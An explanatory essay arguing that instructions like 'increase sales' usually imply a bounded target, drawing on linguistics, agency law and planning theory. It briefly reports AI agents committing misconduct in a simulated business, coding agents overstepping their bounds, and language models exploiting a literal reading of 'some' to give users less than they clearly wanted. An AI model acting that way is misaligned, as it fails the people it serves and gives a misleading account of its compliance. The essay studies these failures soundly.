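# Why human goal statements are rarely meant as literal maximization targets

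## What can "increase sales" mean?

A goal statement says what someone wants to happen. Statements such as "increase sales", "get more followers" and "cut the waiting list" give the direction of the change but not the amount, so the listener has to work out whether the speaker means "as much as possible" or "enough". Linguists, economists, psychologists and lawyers have worked on parts of that question, and people who build AI systems now need an answer too.

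The owner of a small shop that sells 1,000 jars of jam a month tells an assistant to "increase sales." The owner is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. The assistant is the *agent*, the person or AI system given the goal to pursue. Sales are the *named quantity*, the measurable thing in the goal statement. Principal and agent are old legal terms. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

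### Four interpretations

If the owner wanted any increase at all, the assistant could succeed by putting a sign in the window and selling 1,001 jars, one more than last month. It might even succeed by doing nothing, because sales go up and down by chance. If they scatter evenly around 1,000, they will exceed 1,000 in about half of all months. This reading fits the words, but hardly any owner would be happy with the result.

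Perhaps, though, the rent is going up and the owner needs to sell about 1,200 jars to cover it. That figure is the owner's *aspiration level*, the lowest outcome the owner would count as satisfactory. The owner may never have stated it or even worked it out, so the assistant has to ask for it or estimate it, then try to increase sales only until they reach it. Economists call this satisficing.

An owner with bigger plans might want steady growth with no stated end. At 2 percent a month, the shop would sell about 1,268 jars a month after one year and about 3,281 after five. The assistant's job would never be finished for good, but each month the assistant could stop once sales had grown by 2 percent.

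The last reading is the largest possible increase. The assistant ranks every available action by the extra sales it would bring and stops only when no remaining action would add any. The results depend heavily on what "sales" measures. Suppose the shop sells 1,000 jars a month at $6 each, each jar costs $3 to make, and every dollar off the price sells another 200 jars. If sales means jars, the best price is zero, and the shop gives away 2,200 jars a month and loses $6,600. If sales means revenue, the best price is $5.50, which raises monthly revenue from $6,000 to $6,050 but cuts profit from $3,000 to $2,750. An owner who cared only about profit would raise the price to $7, and sales would fall to 800 jars.

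The *maximizing reading* of a goal statement is that the agent should make the named quantity as large as it can. The *bounded reading* is that the statement gives a direction and implies a level that would be enough. In the jam shop, giving jars away fits the maximizing reading, and working up to 1,200 fits the bounded one. "Any increase" and "steady growth" fit neither, so rejecting the maximizing reading does not establish the bounded one. The owner clearly does not want to give the jam away, which rules out the maximizing reading for this shop. But it does not show that the owner has a sufficient level in mind, because an owner who wants sales to grow 2 percent a month forever would object to free jam too.

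### Words, wants and duties

People arguing about sentences like "increase sales" tend to mix up what the words mean, what the speaker wants, and what the agent should therefore do. These are separate questions that require different evidence.

Evidence for what "increase sales" means comes from how competent speakers judge cases and from what linguists know about expressions of change and comparison. At 1,001 jars, the assistant has increased sales. An owner might understandably be annoyed, but it would be false to say that the assistant "didn't increase sales."

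The annoyance is evidence about what the owner wants. So are the rent bill, the size of the kitchen, the advertising budget, the owner's answer to "would 1,200 do?" and what the owner does once sales reach 1,200. That behaviour is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel describes a difficulty that AI researchers call degeneracy: for any behaviour we observe, a large set of goals would make that behaviour the best choice. An owner who stops at 1,200 jars may be satisfied with that number, or may want the highest possible profit and be unable to sell more jars at a profit.

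The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines an implicature as something that a speaker means, implies or suggests, distinct from what the speaker says. *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a chapter on how people use language in context, finds the idea already in John Stuart Mill. If I tell you that I saw some of your children today, you will infer that I did not see them all, since otherwise I would probably have said so. By the same reasoning, an owner who wanted as many sales as possible would probably have said that. But Mill added that the inference works only if I knew whether the children I saw were all of them. This condition also limits the bounded reading, because an owner who has never thought about how many jars would be enough cannot have conveyed a number, and at most has conveyed that some moderate number would do.

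What the agent should do depends on what the person wants, but also on the agent's authority, the consequences of a mistake and who would bear them. Gabriel distinguishes between AI systems that do what a person instructs, what the person intends, and what is in the person's interest. He points out that people's intentions can be misinformed or harmful. If selling 1,200 jars at the current margin still won't cover the new rent, a good assistant says so.

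Agency law interprets instructions by a standard of reasonableness. Under the rule reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent may take the actions that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, plus acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. The casebook uses a brake repair to examine whether the customer must expressly authorize each turn of the wrench, and whether the same request would authorize a research laboratory for new braking technology. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), which applies agency law to AI, adds that the agent must reasonably infer from the instructions what the principal wants, and must sometimes go back and ask.

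The rule supports neither reading on its own. An agent who reasonably believes that the owner wants every possible sale may pursue every possible sale, within the law. But under the rule, an agent can't conclude that an action is permitted just because the wording of the instruction allows it.

Some of the three claims can also be true when others are false. Even if an owner wants as many sales as possible, the assistant should still check before spending the shop's savings on billboards. And someone can think AI agents should stop early by default, because a warehouse of unsold jam is harder to undo than a missed sale, without believing that most principals have a sufficient level in mind.

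### Limits on the amount and limits on the means

"As many sales as possible, honestly" limits only the means, while "Get me to 1,200 jars, I don't care how" limits only the amount. Most real instructions carry some unspoken limit on means, but this doesn't prove that they also limit the amount, since an owner who forbids lying to customers may still want every honest sale there is.

The two merge easily in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which says that computer science and law both try to ensure that an agent does what the principal desires "and no more". "No more" could mean no more jars, or no actions that the principal did not want. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay that proposes a measure of how far AI systems depart from what users mean, comes closer to separating them. In one type of failure it describes, the agent misreads the request, such as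 by buying a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. In another, the agent does the right task but causes harm in the process, such as by hacking an airline to book a flight. The plantation is far more coffee than the user wanted, whereas the flight is the one seat the user wanted and all the harm lies in how the agent got it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete instructions, similarly separates gaps in the goal (including what counts as completion) from gaps in the restrictions.

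Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports on AI agents that turned to misconduct while running a simulated vending business. Because the researchers had told the agents to maximize profits, the case is about the means they used to pursue that goal and cannot show how anyone should interpret the word "increase".

In practice, limits on the method and the amount affect each other. An honest jam shop in a small town may run out of willing customers at 1,500 jars, so honesty limits its sales. But that limit is only the point where the assistant can't find more buyers. If a tour company adds the town to its route, an assistant told to sell "as many as possible, honestly" has to pursue the tourists, while one told to sell "about 1,200" can leave them alone. An assistant with no limit on the amount will also have more opportunities to act unfairly,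 because the last few jars are usually the hardest to sell fairly.

### Why AI agents made the question practical

A shop owner who asks a human assistant to increase sales rarely has to say when to stop. The assistant gets tired, has to be paid, knows roughly what kind of shop it is and sees the owner every morning. If the assistant started giving jam away, the owner would notice the same day. These limits provide a *stopping rule*, a condition under which an agent ends its effort.

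Kolt describes AI agents that accept lengthy, open-ended goals, make their own plans and carry them out with limited human oversight. Such agents can act for hours. In the article's main example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. That instruction includes an amount, a budget and a rough deadline, all of which "increase sales" leaves out, but it still doesn't specify which platform, customers or marketing methods to choose.

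How much is missing from an instruction depends on who hears it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts an instruction as underspecified when its words and the available context don't settle which actions the user wants, so the same sentence can be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. An assistant who has worked in the shop for ten years can infer more from "increase sales" than an AI agent that got access to the shop's accounts this morning.

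Anthropic wants Claude to interpret such requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, and a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want a new essay. By that standard, Claude would be reading "increase sales" too literally if it aimed to sell one extra jar of jam, and too liberally if it tried to build a national jam brand.

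OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), calls for an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must pause. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. Timers and spending caps are useful even if nobody has decided what "increase sales" meant, because they stop an agent whether or not the owner has the increase they wanted. But OpenAI also wants each action to be proportionate to the objective, and nobody can judge whether a $2,000 advertising campaign is proportionate to "increase sales" without some idea of how large an increase the owner wants.

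Both documents describe intended behaviour, but actual agents do not always behave that way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that five widely used coding-agent setups overstepped their bounds in systematic ways when instructions were incomplete.

### The thesis and the main objections

The thesis is that when people ask someone to increase a quantity, they rarely want as much as the agent could produce, and usually want more only up to a level that would be enough. That level can be vague and can change over time. The thesis applies to ordinary-language requests to employees, contractors and AI agents, but not to formal objectives that engineers write into programs, where "maximize" is meant literally.

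The claim that people rarely want "increase sales" taken as a literal maximization target allows for exceptions, such as a sales director who wants every sale the market will bear. It would be false if most people who set this goal, on hearing that sales had reached a comfortable level, told the agent to carry on at any cost. The thesis also holds that people usually want a sufficient level of sales. This second claim needs more evidence because it has to rule out steady growth, as well as the maximum, as the usual meaning.

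There are several serious objections to the bounded reading. An owner who mentions no ceiling may not have one, and the listener should not invent it. Companies, investors and charities often do want growth without a stated end. People who reach a target tend to set a higher one, so "enough" may only be temporary. An owner who stops at 1,200 jars because the next jar is more trouble than it is worth may still be maximizing something, such as profit or a good life, in which case the bounded reading is another description of maximization. Many of the limits that people observe come from the effort the work takes people, and cheap AI labour could remove them. An assistant also has very little to aim at when the owner has never stated an aspiration level and may never have formed one.

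## What do words such as "increase" and "more" literally ask for?

Selling 1,001 jars after a month of 1,000 counts as increasing sales, even if the owner thinks the gain is too small to matter. Linguists who study comparison can explain why, and can partly explain how an assistant gets from such a weak instruction to something worth doing. The rest depends on what the assistant knows about the owner.

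Theories of meaning mostly deal with statements, which are true or false, unlike instructions. But the assistant has carried out the instruction "increase sales" once the statement "the assistant increased sales" is true. A theory that explains when the statement is true therefore also explains the least the assistant must do to comply.

### More than before

The usual analysis of comparatives relies on degrees, which are points on a scale such as height, price or number of jars. The linguist Christopher Kennedy, in *Comparatives, Semantics of* (2004), uses two of Saturn's moons as an example. "Titan is larger than Hyperion" is true if the greatest degree of size that Titan reaches lies above the greatest that Hyperion reaches. An equivalent version is that there is some degree *d* such that Titan is at least as large as *d* and Hyperion is not:

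∃*d* [size(Titan) ≥ *d* and not size(Hyperion) ≥ *d*]

The jam shop example compares two months. This month's sales are higher if they reach some number that last month's did not. If the shop sold 1,000 jars last month, any larger number meets this condition, whether it is 1,001, 1,200 or 2,200.

The size of a difference matters for a plain adjective such as "long". In *Modes of Comparison*, Kennedy compares a 600-word essay with a 597-word one. "This essay is longer than that one" is a good description, but "Compared to that essay, this one is long" is odd, because "long" requires a length that stands out and a three-word difference doesn't. An owner who asked for "high sales" would be asking for a level that stands out in the circumstances, which is at least similar to an aspiration level. "Higher sales" sets no such level, since sales can be higher every month for years and still be low.

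"More" works similarly. In *What more Is* (2018), Wellwood argues, following earlier work by Joan Bresnan, that "more" combines "much" with the "-er" of "larger". English speakers pronounce the "much" in "as much coffee" and "too much coffee", but fuse it with "-er" in "more coffee". "Much" supplies something to measure, and "-er" means that one measurement exceeds another. For a noun like "coffee", what is measured can vary, but for a plural noun it is always number. "Sell more jars" is therefore a request for a higher number of jars, which the assistant could meet by putting the same amount of jam into smaller ones. "Get more followers" is a request for a higher number of followers, so one extra account is enough, whether or not its owner ever reads a post.

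### Verbs of gradual change

"Increase" differs from "more" in describing something that happens over time. Jennifer Hay, Kennedy and Beth Levin analysed verbs of this kind in 1999, and Kennedy and Levin, in *Measure of Change*, published in 2008, developed the analysis. Linguists call the verbs degree achievements. "Widen", "cool", "dry" and "straighten" are typical examples. Kennedy and Levin propose that such a verb contains a *measure-of-change function*, which gives the difference between how much of a property something has at the end of an event and how much it had at the beginning:

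change = final degree − initial degree

If the shop goes from 1,000 jars to 1,001, the change is 1. How large the change must be for the verb to apply depends partly on the scale that measures it. Kennedy explains in *The composition of incremental change* that every such scale has a minimum, because whatever changes has to start from some value. A listener can always take that minimum as the threshold, in which case any change above zero makes the verb true.

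Some scales, called closed scales, also have a top. Dryness has one, since a shirt can be completely dry, but width doesn't. When a verb describes a change on a closed scale, listeners normally take it to mean that the change reached the top. "The shirt dried" suggests a dry shirt, and "straighten the sign" is a request for a straight sign, not for one that leans a little less. Kennedy suggests that listeners prefer the strongest meaning the word allows. This preference is only a default, since we can also say that a shirt dried on the line for a few minutes before a shower soaked it.

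"Widen" has an open scale, so there is no maximum for listeners to choose as the endpoint. "The canyon widened" is true if the canyon became any wider, so a canyon that is widening has already widened. It also sounds natural to say that the canyon widened *for* a million years but strange to say that it widened *in* a million years, because "in" measures the time taken to finish and "widen" doesn't specify a finish.

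"Increase" behaves like "widen". Sales can increase for a year, sales that are increasing have already increased, and people don't describe sales as "completely increased". Kennedy and Levin developed their theory mainly for verbs that come from adjectives, which "increase" does not, so applying the theory to it is an extension. But they believe that a measure of change underlies a much wider range of verbs, and "increase" directly names a change in amount.

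Adding a number gives the change an endpoint. "The canyon widened 30 kilometres" describes a completed change in which the canyon became 30 kilometres wider than it was, not 30 kilometres wide. Likewise, if the shop sells 1,000 jars of jam, "increase sales to 1,200" means selling 200 more, while "increase sales by 1,200" means selling 2,200 in total, which is what the shop would sell if it gave the jam away.

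English also has goal statements that direct an agent to the end of a scale. A hospital manager who says "clear the waiting list" wants nobody left on it, so only the largest possible reduction is enough. If the manager says "cut the waiting list", a list one patient shorter literally meets the request. "Increase" works like "cut", since any rise satisfies it and nothing in its meaning calls for the maximum.

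### From one jar to a worthwhile increase

The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the term "implicature", explained how listeners get more out of a sentence than its literal meaning. They assume the speaker is being cooperative and chose those words for a reason, then work out what the speaker must have in mind if that assumption is true.

Suppose the owner asks for more sales, and the assistant expects the work to take ten hours at $20 an hour. Each extra jar earns the shop $3 before wages, so if the increase lasts only a month, the shop must sell 67 extra jars to recover the $200 in wages. The owner can roughly work this out too. A sensible person wouldn't ask for something that leaves the shop poorer, so the owner must want an increase large enough to be worth the request. It probably also has to be large enough to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of the business. The lowest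 sales figure that would satisfy the owner has therefore risen from 1,001 jars to at least about 1,067, though the meaning of "increase" hasn't changed.

When a shop owner says "increase sales", the assistant infers that the owner isn't asking for the maximum, because the owner could have said "sell as much as you possibly can" and didn't. Linguists call this inference a *scalar implicature* because it depends on a stronger expression that the speaker could have used. "Sell as much as you possibly can" is stronger because, wherever sales can rise at all, anyone who carries it out also increases sales, but someone can increase sales without reaching the maximum. Mill's example works the same way. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children" infers that the speaker didn't see all of them, because the speaker could have said "all".

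When a shop owner says "increase sales", a listener may infer that she wants more than a trivial rise but less than the maximum possible. Neither inference is part of the literal meaning, because she can cancel either one without contradicting herself. She can say "increase sales, and don't stop until nobody in town will buy another jar" or "increase sales, even one jar would cheer me up". If "increase" literally meant "increase to a moderate level", both would sound like mistakes.

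The second inference is also weaker than it may look. If the owner wasn't asking for the maximum, the assistant may stop short of it, but it doesn't follow that the assistant must. Someone who asks a neighbour to "bring some chairs" hasn't asked for every chair in the house, but may be delighted to get them all. An assistant who stops at a worthwhile 1,300 jars has done what the owner asked. Whether it would be wrong to continue to 2,000 depends on what the extra 700 jars cost and whether the owner has a use for them.

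### When "as much as possible" goes without saying

People also leave out "as much as possible" when they think it is obvious. When someone selling a house tells the estate agent to "get me a better offer", both know the seller wants the best offer available. A coach who shouts "faster" at a sprinter wants the sprinter to run as fast as possible. Leaving out the phrase therefore doesn't prove that the speaker wants less than the maximum.

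How much an assistant can learn from hearing only "increase sales" depends on how often people who want the maximum say so. Suppose that of 100 shop owners, 50 want as many sales as possible and 50 want some lower level. The second group all say just "increase sales". If 40 of the maximizers ask explicitly for the maximum, the other 10 also say just "increase sales", so the chance that an owner who says this is a maximizer is 10 in 60, or about 17 percent. If only 5 of the maximizers ask explicitly, the chance is 45 in 95, or about 47 percent, which is barely below the 50 percent the assistant started with.

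The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. An owner with a sufficient level in mind could have said "increase sales to about 1,200" or "increase sales a bit". The owner didn't, so perhaps there is no such level. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. "Some" is weaker than "all", but it is also weaker than "some but not all", and a listener who took the speaker to be rejecting both alternatives would end up with a contradiction. A common answer is that listeners consider only alternatives that are no more complicated than what the speaker said, so they consider "all", which is as simple as "some", but not the longer "some but not all".

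That answer rules out "increase sales to about 1,200" because it is longer than "increase sales", but it also rules out "increase sales as much as possible" for the same reason. The best remaining alternative is "maximize sales", which is as long as "increase sales". A sales director who uses both phrases at work and chooses "increase" is therefore probably telling the listener that the request is not to maximize, but a listener can't infer this from a jam-maker who has never used the word "maximize".

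So what the owner could have said, but didn't, gives the assistant a reason not to assume the maximizing reading. The strength of that reason depends on the speaker and the business. The assistant can't use it to work out a figure such as 1,200, which has to come from facts about the shop and its owner.

### An instruction with no finish

The best linguistic objection to the bounded reading is that "increase sales" may describe an activity to keep up, like "watch the till", if the scale is open and nothing in "increase" marks a finish. An assistant who watched the till until eleven and then left did watch it, but the owner wanted it watched until somebody took over. On this view, increasing sales is a standing duty that no level of sales completes.

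An observation about comparatives that Kennedy credits to the linguist Osamu Sawada also supports the objector. People can naturally say "That essay is longer than this one, and it's already quite long", so a comparative does not suggest that the thing doesn't already have the property. Likewise, an owner can say "sales are already high, and I want you to increase them". If "increase" suggested that sales were still below a satisfactory level, that sentence should sound at least a little strange.

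This is a good argument that the bounded reading isn't built into the verb, and it fits the owner who wants steady growth. It doesn't support the maximizing reading, though, because having no endpoint is different from having a very distant one. The parts of an activity fit the same description as the whole. Half an hour of stirring jam is still stirring jam, and six months of increasing sales is still increasing sales. But if the goal is to "sell as many jars as possible" and the most the shop could sell is 2,200, then selling 2,199 is a failure. A maximum is therefore the most demanding endpoint available, and the speaker has to add it to an open-scale verb, just as they would have to add "by 200 jars".

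Keeping up an activity doesn't require any particular pace either. If an assistant sold one more jar each month than the month before, monthly sales would increase the whole time but reach only 1,060 after five years. The owner would presumably have replaced the assistant by then because the increase was too small to be worth asking for, which is also why 1,001 jars was disappointing in the first month.

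Linguists also disagree about whether open-scale verbs always lack an endpoint. McNally (2017), in *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements*, discusses sentences such as "The construction company took one year to widen the road". The year is how long the company took to finish, even though the sentence gives no target width and the road may still be narrow. The widening is complete when it reaches what McNally calls an "implicit goal", the amount the company intended. A speaker can infer that the company knows this amount without knowing it themselves.

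Kennedy and Levin discussed "The soup cooled in 10 minutes", where the soup has not reached the lowest possible temperature. They suggested that a suitable temperature had become part of the conventional meaning of "cool". McNally replies with more cases, including people who finish sharpening a pencil or sweetening wine to their taste. She argues that the more such cases there are, the harder it is to believe that each verb has its own conventional stopping point. It is more plausible that people take the stopping point from the situation.

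If McNally is right, "increase sales" can have an unstated endpoint, which the bounded reading needs. But that requires someone to have an endpoint in mind. "We've finished widening the road" is an ordinary remark, whereas "we've finished increasing sales" sounds odd unless the shop had a target. A road plan gives the width, and the company doing the widening has usually seen the plan. In the jam shop, only the owner knows the target, if there is one, but the assistant does the work.

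Linguists still disagree about the theory. In *On the semantic structure of deadjectival verbs* (2024), Schindler reviews the competing analyses, including McNally's, and concludes that Kennedy and Levin's is the most accurate once linguists separate whether a change has an endpoint from whether the thing ends up with the property. Dirtying a shirt, for instance, leaves it dirty, even though no shirt can be maximally dirty. Smith and Yu, in *Decomposing Degree Achievements*, reject measure-of-change functions altogether. They split "widen" into an event and a resulting state of being wider, and base their case on how measurements such as "30 kilometres" interact with the word "again". This dispute hardly matters for the jam shop, because Smith and Yu's analysis still involves a comparison, and 1,001 jars is more than 1,000.

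### Language models and the word "some"

A listener can understand what a speaker wants and still do only the literal minimum. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether language models do this in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told each model that it had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, that it should keep as many as possible, and that it must comply with the user's request. The user then asked for "some". Giving none would be disobedience, and giving several would be ordinary compliance. Giving exactly one was the loophole, because it fit a very literal reading of "some" and let the model keep all the others.

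The researchers varied the stock from 10 objects to 10,000. They also varied the price of the objects, from paper clips to sports cars, with the stock fixed at 100. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in about two-thirds of trials (318 of 480). Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash also used the loophole. Both would give just one object even from a stock of 10,000, and price made no clear difference. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen series, generally gave more than one.

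Misunderstanding does not explain the result. In a separate multiple-choice test, Choi and colleagues asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini, answered "more than one" every time. In one explanation, about pencils, Llama wrote that "some" was ambiguous and chose "the smallest possible quantity, which is 1". The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect what produced the answer, but the multiple-choice results don't depend on them.

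A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which people can group in two ways. In a card game, the researchers swapped the payoffs to see whether a model would change its grouping to get a higher score. Several sometimes did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more often than Gemini or GPT-4o, though far from every time it could. A version about tax law is harder to interpret because many of the models judged that the government would prefer the client to pay less, so they may not have treated the loophole as conflicting with what the government wanted.

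These experiments tested "some" and ambiguous rules, not "increase", and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers also gave the models a competing goal, telling them to keep as much as possible or score as highly as possible. Without such a goal, a model has little reason to hand over only one ring when it recognizes that the user wants several. But ordinary business instructions often conflict. An owner who says "increase sales" may also have told the agent to spend as little as possible on advertising, and an agent that treated "increase" as Llama treated "some" would sell one more jar and report that it had followed the instruction.

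## Why does a goal that serves a larger plan have limits?

A company widening a road knows when it is finished because the plan specifies a width. A business owner who says "increase sales" rarely has a plan that exact, but does have other plans, such as paying the rent and getting home by six. Philosophers of action have explained how a person's plans limit what they do to carry out any one of them.

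### Plans with gaps

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of planning on the fact that thinking takes time. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack used it to design the reasoning part of an artificial agent. They point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that upset its assumptions. Someone who compared every possible action at every moment would get nothing done. But once they have settled on going to a meeting, they can stop asking whether to go and start working out how to get there.

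Such plans are partial. In one example, a woman plans to give a lecture until noon, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and then collect her child from school. She hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run, which route to take to the bookshop or how to pay for the book. She can leave these gaps for a while, but she has to fill them in time to act. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence.

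A person's other plans limit how she can carry out a given plan. Suppose she plans to buy a book but also plans to spend all her cash at lunch. She can't plan to pay cash for the book, but she can still plan to buy it with a credit card. According to *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the demand that plans be consistent and stable creates a "filter of admissibility" on solutions. She normally rules out an option that clashes with an existing plan before weighing it against anything else.

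"Increase sales" is a partial plan too, because the owner has settled on an end and left the means to the assistant. Suppose the owner also plans to pay the rent from the shop's account on the first of the month and to close on Sundays. Spending the rent money on a billboard or opening on Sundays might sell more jam, but the filter excludes both because they conflict with those plans. The owner doesn't have to have thought about billboards, because the plan to pay the rent already rules out every other use of that money.

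The filter has exceptions. If a supermarket chain offers to stock the jam on condition that the shop delivers on Sundays, the owner will want to consider it. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override that reopens part of a plan when something important enough comes up. An agent loses the benefit of having plans if it reopens them too readily, but it would miss the supermarket's offer if it never did. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani suggests that the agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on some measure that takes almost no effort to check. For the jam shop, that measure could be the size of the supermarket's order.

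Philosophers disagree about how much authority plans should have. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's essays, explains the worry about "plan-worship", which is that sticking to a plan looks pigheaded when breaking it would clearly turn out better. Bratman's later answer relies on how much people care about governing their own lives. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, would give intentions a much smaller role in the theory of rationality and return the main role to actions. The dispute matters less to an assistant than to an owner, because the rent money belongs to the owner, who can decide whether to reopen the plan for it.

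### From a wardrobe to a career

Bratman's filter explains why the owner would reject certain ways of selling jam. In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz gives a reason the owner would want to limit the pursuit of sales itself.

People have some goals only because those goals serve others. In Schmidtz's example, someone wants a better wardrobe because they care about their appearance, cares about their appearance because they want a promotion, and wants the promotion because they care about their career. If this person skips work to shop for suits, they improve their wardrobe but lose the promotion it was meant to help them get.

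Schmidtz calls the best possible result in one part of life a local optimum, and the best possible result for life as a whole a global optimum. Pursuing every local optimum is a poor way to reach the global one, because the parts of a life compete for the same time and money. People therefore limit their narrower pursuits more than circumstances require. Without such limits, Schmidtz writes, pursuing the best in each part of life would often be "neurotic and even stupid". House-hunters, for example, decide how long to look, how much to spend and which neighbourhoods to consider. They knock only at houses with a "for sale" sign, although some of the neighbours might sell too.

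The limits come from the broader goal. Someone who buys clothes to help their career can decide how much to spend based on what the career requires, whereas someone who cared only about clothes would always have a reason to buy another jacket.

A house-hunter can limit the effort, by looking for a month and then taking the best house so far, or limit the result, by taking the first house that meets a list of needs. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had resolved to take the first house with at least 85 percent of the features on his list, and he bought the first one he saw because it scored 85 percent. Schmidtz thinks people need both kinds of limit. With only a one-month time limit, Rosenberg would have kept looking for the rest of the month even though he had already found a perfectly good house. Limiting the result let him spend that time on something else.

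### The argument in the jam shop

Applied to the shop, Schmidtz's reasoning has five premises:

1. The owner wants more sales because sales bring in income.
2. The owner wants income because it keeps the shop open and supports a life outside it.
3. If someone wants one thing only for the sake of another, they have no reason to pursue the first where doing so harms the second more than it helps.
4. Beyond some point, pursuing more sales does the owner's income, or the life it supports, more harm than good.
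5. The assistant is pursuing sales on the owner's behalf.

It follows that the assistant should stop pursuing sales where the pursuit harms what the sales are for.

The first, second and fourth premises are empirical. The first is false for an owner who simply loves seeing the jars in every kitchen in town. The third is a claim about rationality that depends heavily on the word "only", because people can come to value a thing for itself as well as for what it leads to. The fifth follows from what an agent is.

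Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the means available. If the assistant can sell more jars only by cutting the price, the harm starts with the first extra jar, because by the shop's figures every cut below $6 reduces profit. If a free listing in a tourist guide brings in customers who pay full price, more sales do no harm until the kitchen reaches capacity.

Suppose the kitchen can produce 1,300 jars a month, and making more requires a second cook at $1,500 a month. Each jar earns $3. The owner makes $3,900 at 1,300 jars. After paying the second cook, the owner makes $3,000 at 1,500 jars and $4,500 at 2,000. Since income falls and then rises as production grows, the argument doesn't establish a single level beyond which the owner wants no more. The owner might still refuse to go to 2,000 if running a kitchen with two cooks means never getting home by six. Even where extra sales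 do no harm, each further dollar may matter less than the last, but that is a separate argument about diminishing returns.

### When may an agent drop a goal?

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned parts of Bratman's theory into formal logic. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, set out to specify exactly when an agent can give up a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use a version with a place for the agent's reason. An agent has a *persistent goal* *p*, for a reason *q*, if it believes that *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until

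it believes *p*, or it believes that *p* will never be true, or it believes that *q* is false.

In other words, the agent can stop once it thinks that it has succeeded, that it can't succeed, or that the reason for trying has gone. To apply the first condition, the agent needs to know what *p* is, and each of the four readings of "increase sales" supplies a different one:

| What the assistant takes the goal to be | When the assistant has achieved it |
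|---|---|
| Sales above 1,000 jars a month | At 1,001 jars |
| Sales of at least 1,200 jars a month | At 1,200 jars |
| Sales as high as possible | When no available action would sell another jar |
| Sales that rise every month without end | Never |

The logic works with any of these, so it doesn't favour the bounded reading. It does show that an agent with no idea what would count as success can stop only if it decides the task is impossible or finds that nobody has a reason to want it done any more.

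Dropping a goal before reaching it can be useful when the larger goal has been met another way. Suppose the owner wanted 200 more jars a month to cover a $600 rise in the rent, and then finds a lodger for the room upstairs who pays $600. The assistant can drop the goal at 1,050 jars, because the rent no longer depends on it. In Levesque and colleagues' account of chains of goals, an agent may give up a lower goal once it has achieved a higher one by another route. Similarly, someone shopping for a suit to help them get a promotion can stop if they get the promotion in their old one.

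Steady growth, the goal in the last row, seems to fit the definition badly because it never comes true. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, address a related problem. The computer scientist Munindar Singh had noticed that, in the original theory, an agent can't intentionally do the same kind of thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that it hasn't yet done the thing. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action together with an outcome. A lumberjack means each stroke of the axe to make a deeper cut than the one before. Similarly, an owner who wants 2 percent growth a month has a goal of 1,020 jars this month and 1,040 the next.

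Later researchers also relaxed the idea that a goal is either done or not done. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Quantifying the Completeness of BDI Goals*, sketch a way for an agent to measure how complete a goal is, which helps it choose between conflicting goals. An assistant that starts with 1,000 jars and aims for 1,200 is three-quarters done at 1,150, a fraction nobody could calculate without the target of 1,200.

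Cohen and Levesque's definition of an *attempt* comes close to the idea of an aspiration level. The definition, which Smith and Cohen borrow in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, includes both what the agent hopes to achieve and a minimum it is determined to achieve. If I ask you to close the door, I hope you will close it, but all I can make sure of is that you heard and understood me. If even that fails, I try again.

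The minimum in this definition is only a floor, since an owner could insist on 1,200 jars and still hope for 2,000.

Levesque and colleagues also consider what happens when two people share a goal. In their example, two cars travel in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. If B recognizes a street and pulls over to enjoy the scenery, A can't tell whether B has found the way or broken down. Levesque and colleagues conclude that someone who privately discovers that a shared goal is achieved or impossible still has to tell the other person. They think this explains why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables, since each side must be able to show the other that it has done what it agreed to do. By the same reasoning, an assistant who believes that 1,200 jars is enough should tell the owner before easing off, but an assistant told only to "increase sales" has nothing definite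 to show.

### Several requirements at once

The chain from wardrobe to career gives each goal one purpose, but in "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964), the economist Herbert Simon argued that a real-life course of action has to meet a whole set of requirements. People often call one of them the goal, but Simon thought the choice was largely arbitrary and that the whole set better deserved the name.

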